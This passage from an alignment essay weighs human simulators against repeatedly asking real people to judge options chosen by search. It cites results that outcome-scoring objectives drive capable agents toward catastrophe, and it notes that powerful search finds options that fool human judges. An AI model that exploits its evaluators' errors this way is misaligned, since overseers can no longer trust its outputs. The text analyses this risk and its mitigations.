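A system that keeps asking real people may never need to extrapolate far. It could search a little, show people the results, retrain the predictor and search again. Developers could also limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. It also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. In the heavy-tailed example above, stopping at 100 options works much better than continuing to a million.

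The best case for a simulator is that asking people may not be practical. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the gain over a random choice, in standard deviations, is at most

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2M)}$$

if every option is relevant to every request. A gain of 3 therefore takes at least 45 comparisons, a gain of 5 takes about 134,000, and a gain of 7 takes about 22 billion. This is probably too pessimistic for human judgment, because the model treats each option's value as unrelated to the others. Real judgments of similar cases are related, and a good predictor can use that. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the most useful comparisons, which could reduce the number further.

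Some decisions must also be made too quickly to ask a person, such as how a driverless car should swerve. An accurate simulator could produce a judgment in time, but so could an outside predictor that people had corrected on enough similar cases.

Other decisions are too hard for people to judge, such as whether a very long computer program is safe. Simulating an ordinary person wouldn't help, because the simulation would miss the same flaws a real person would. The simulated person would need more time or better information than real people have, and developers would then have few real judgments to check the simulated ones against.

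A simulator that copies people accurately will also copy their errors. If the target is informed judgment, human error takes the place of *Z* in the worked example, and a powerful search will find options that fool people. An outside predictor trained on the same people's judgments can also learn these errors, and it adds some of its own. A simulator may have an advantage if developers can correct a specific cause of error, for instance by giving the simulator a fact that people overlooked. But the developers would have to know the fact was missing, and a search over millions of options could find omissions nobody had thought to look for.
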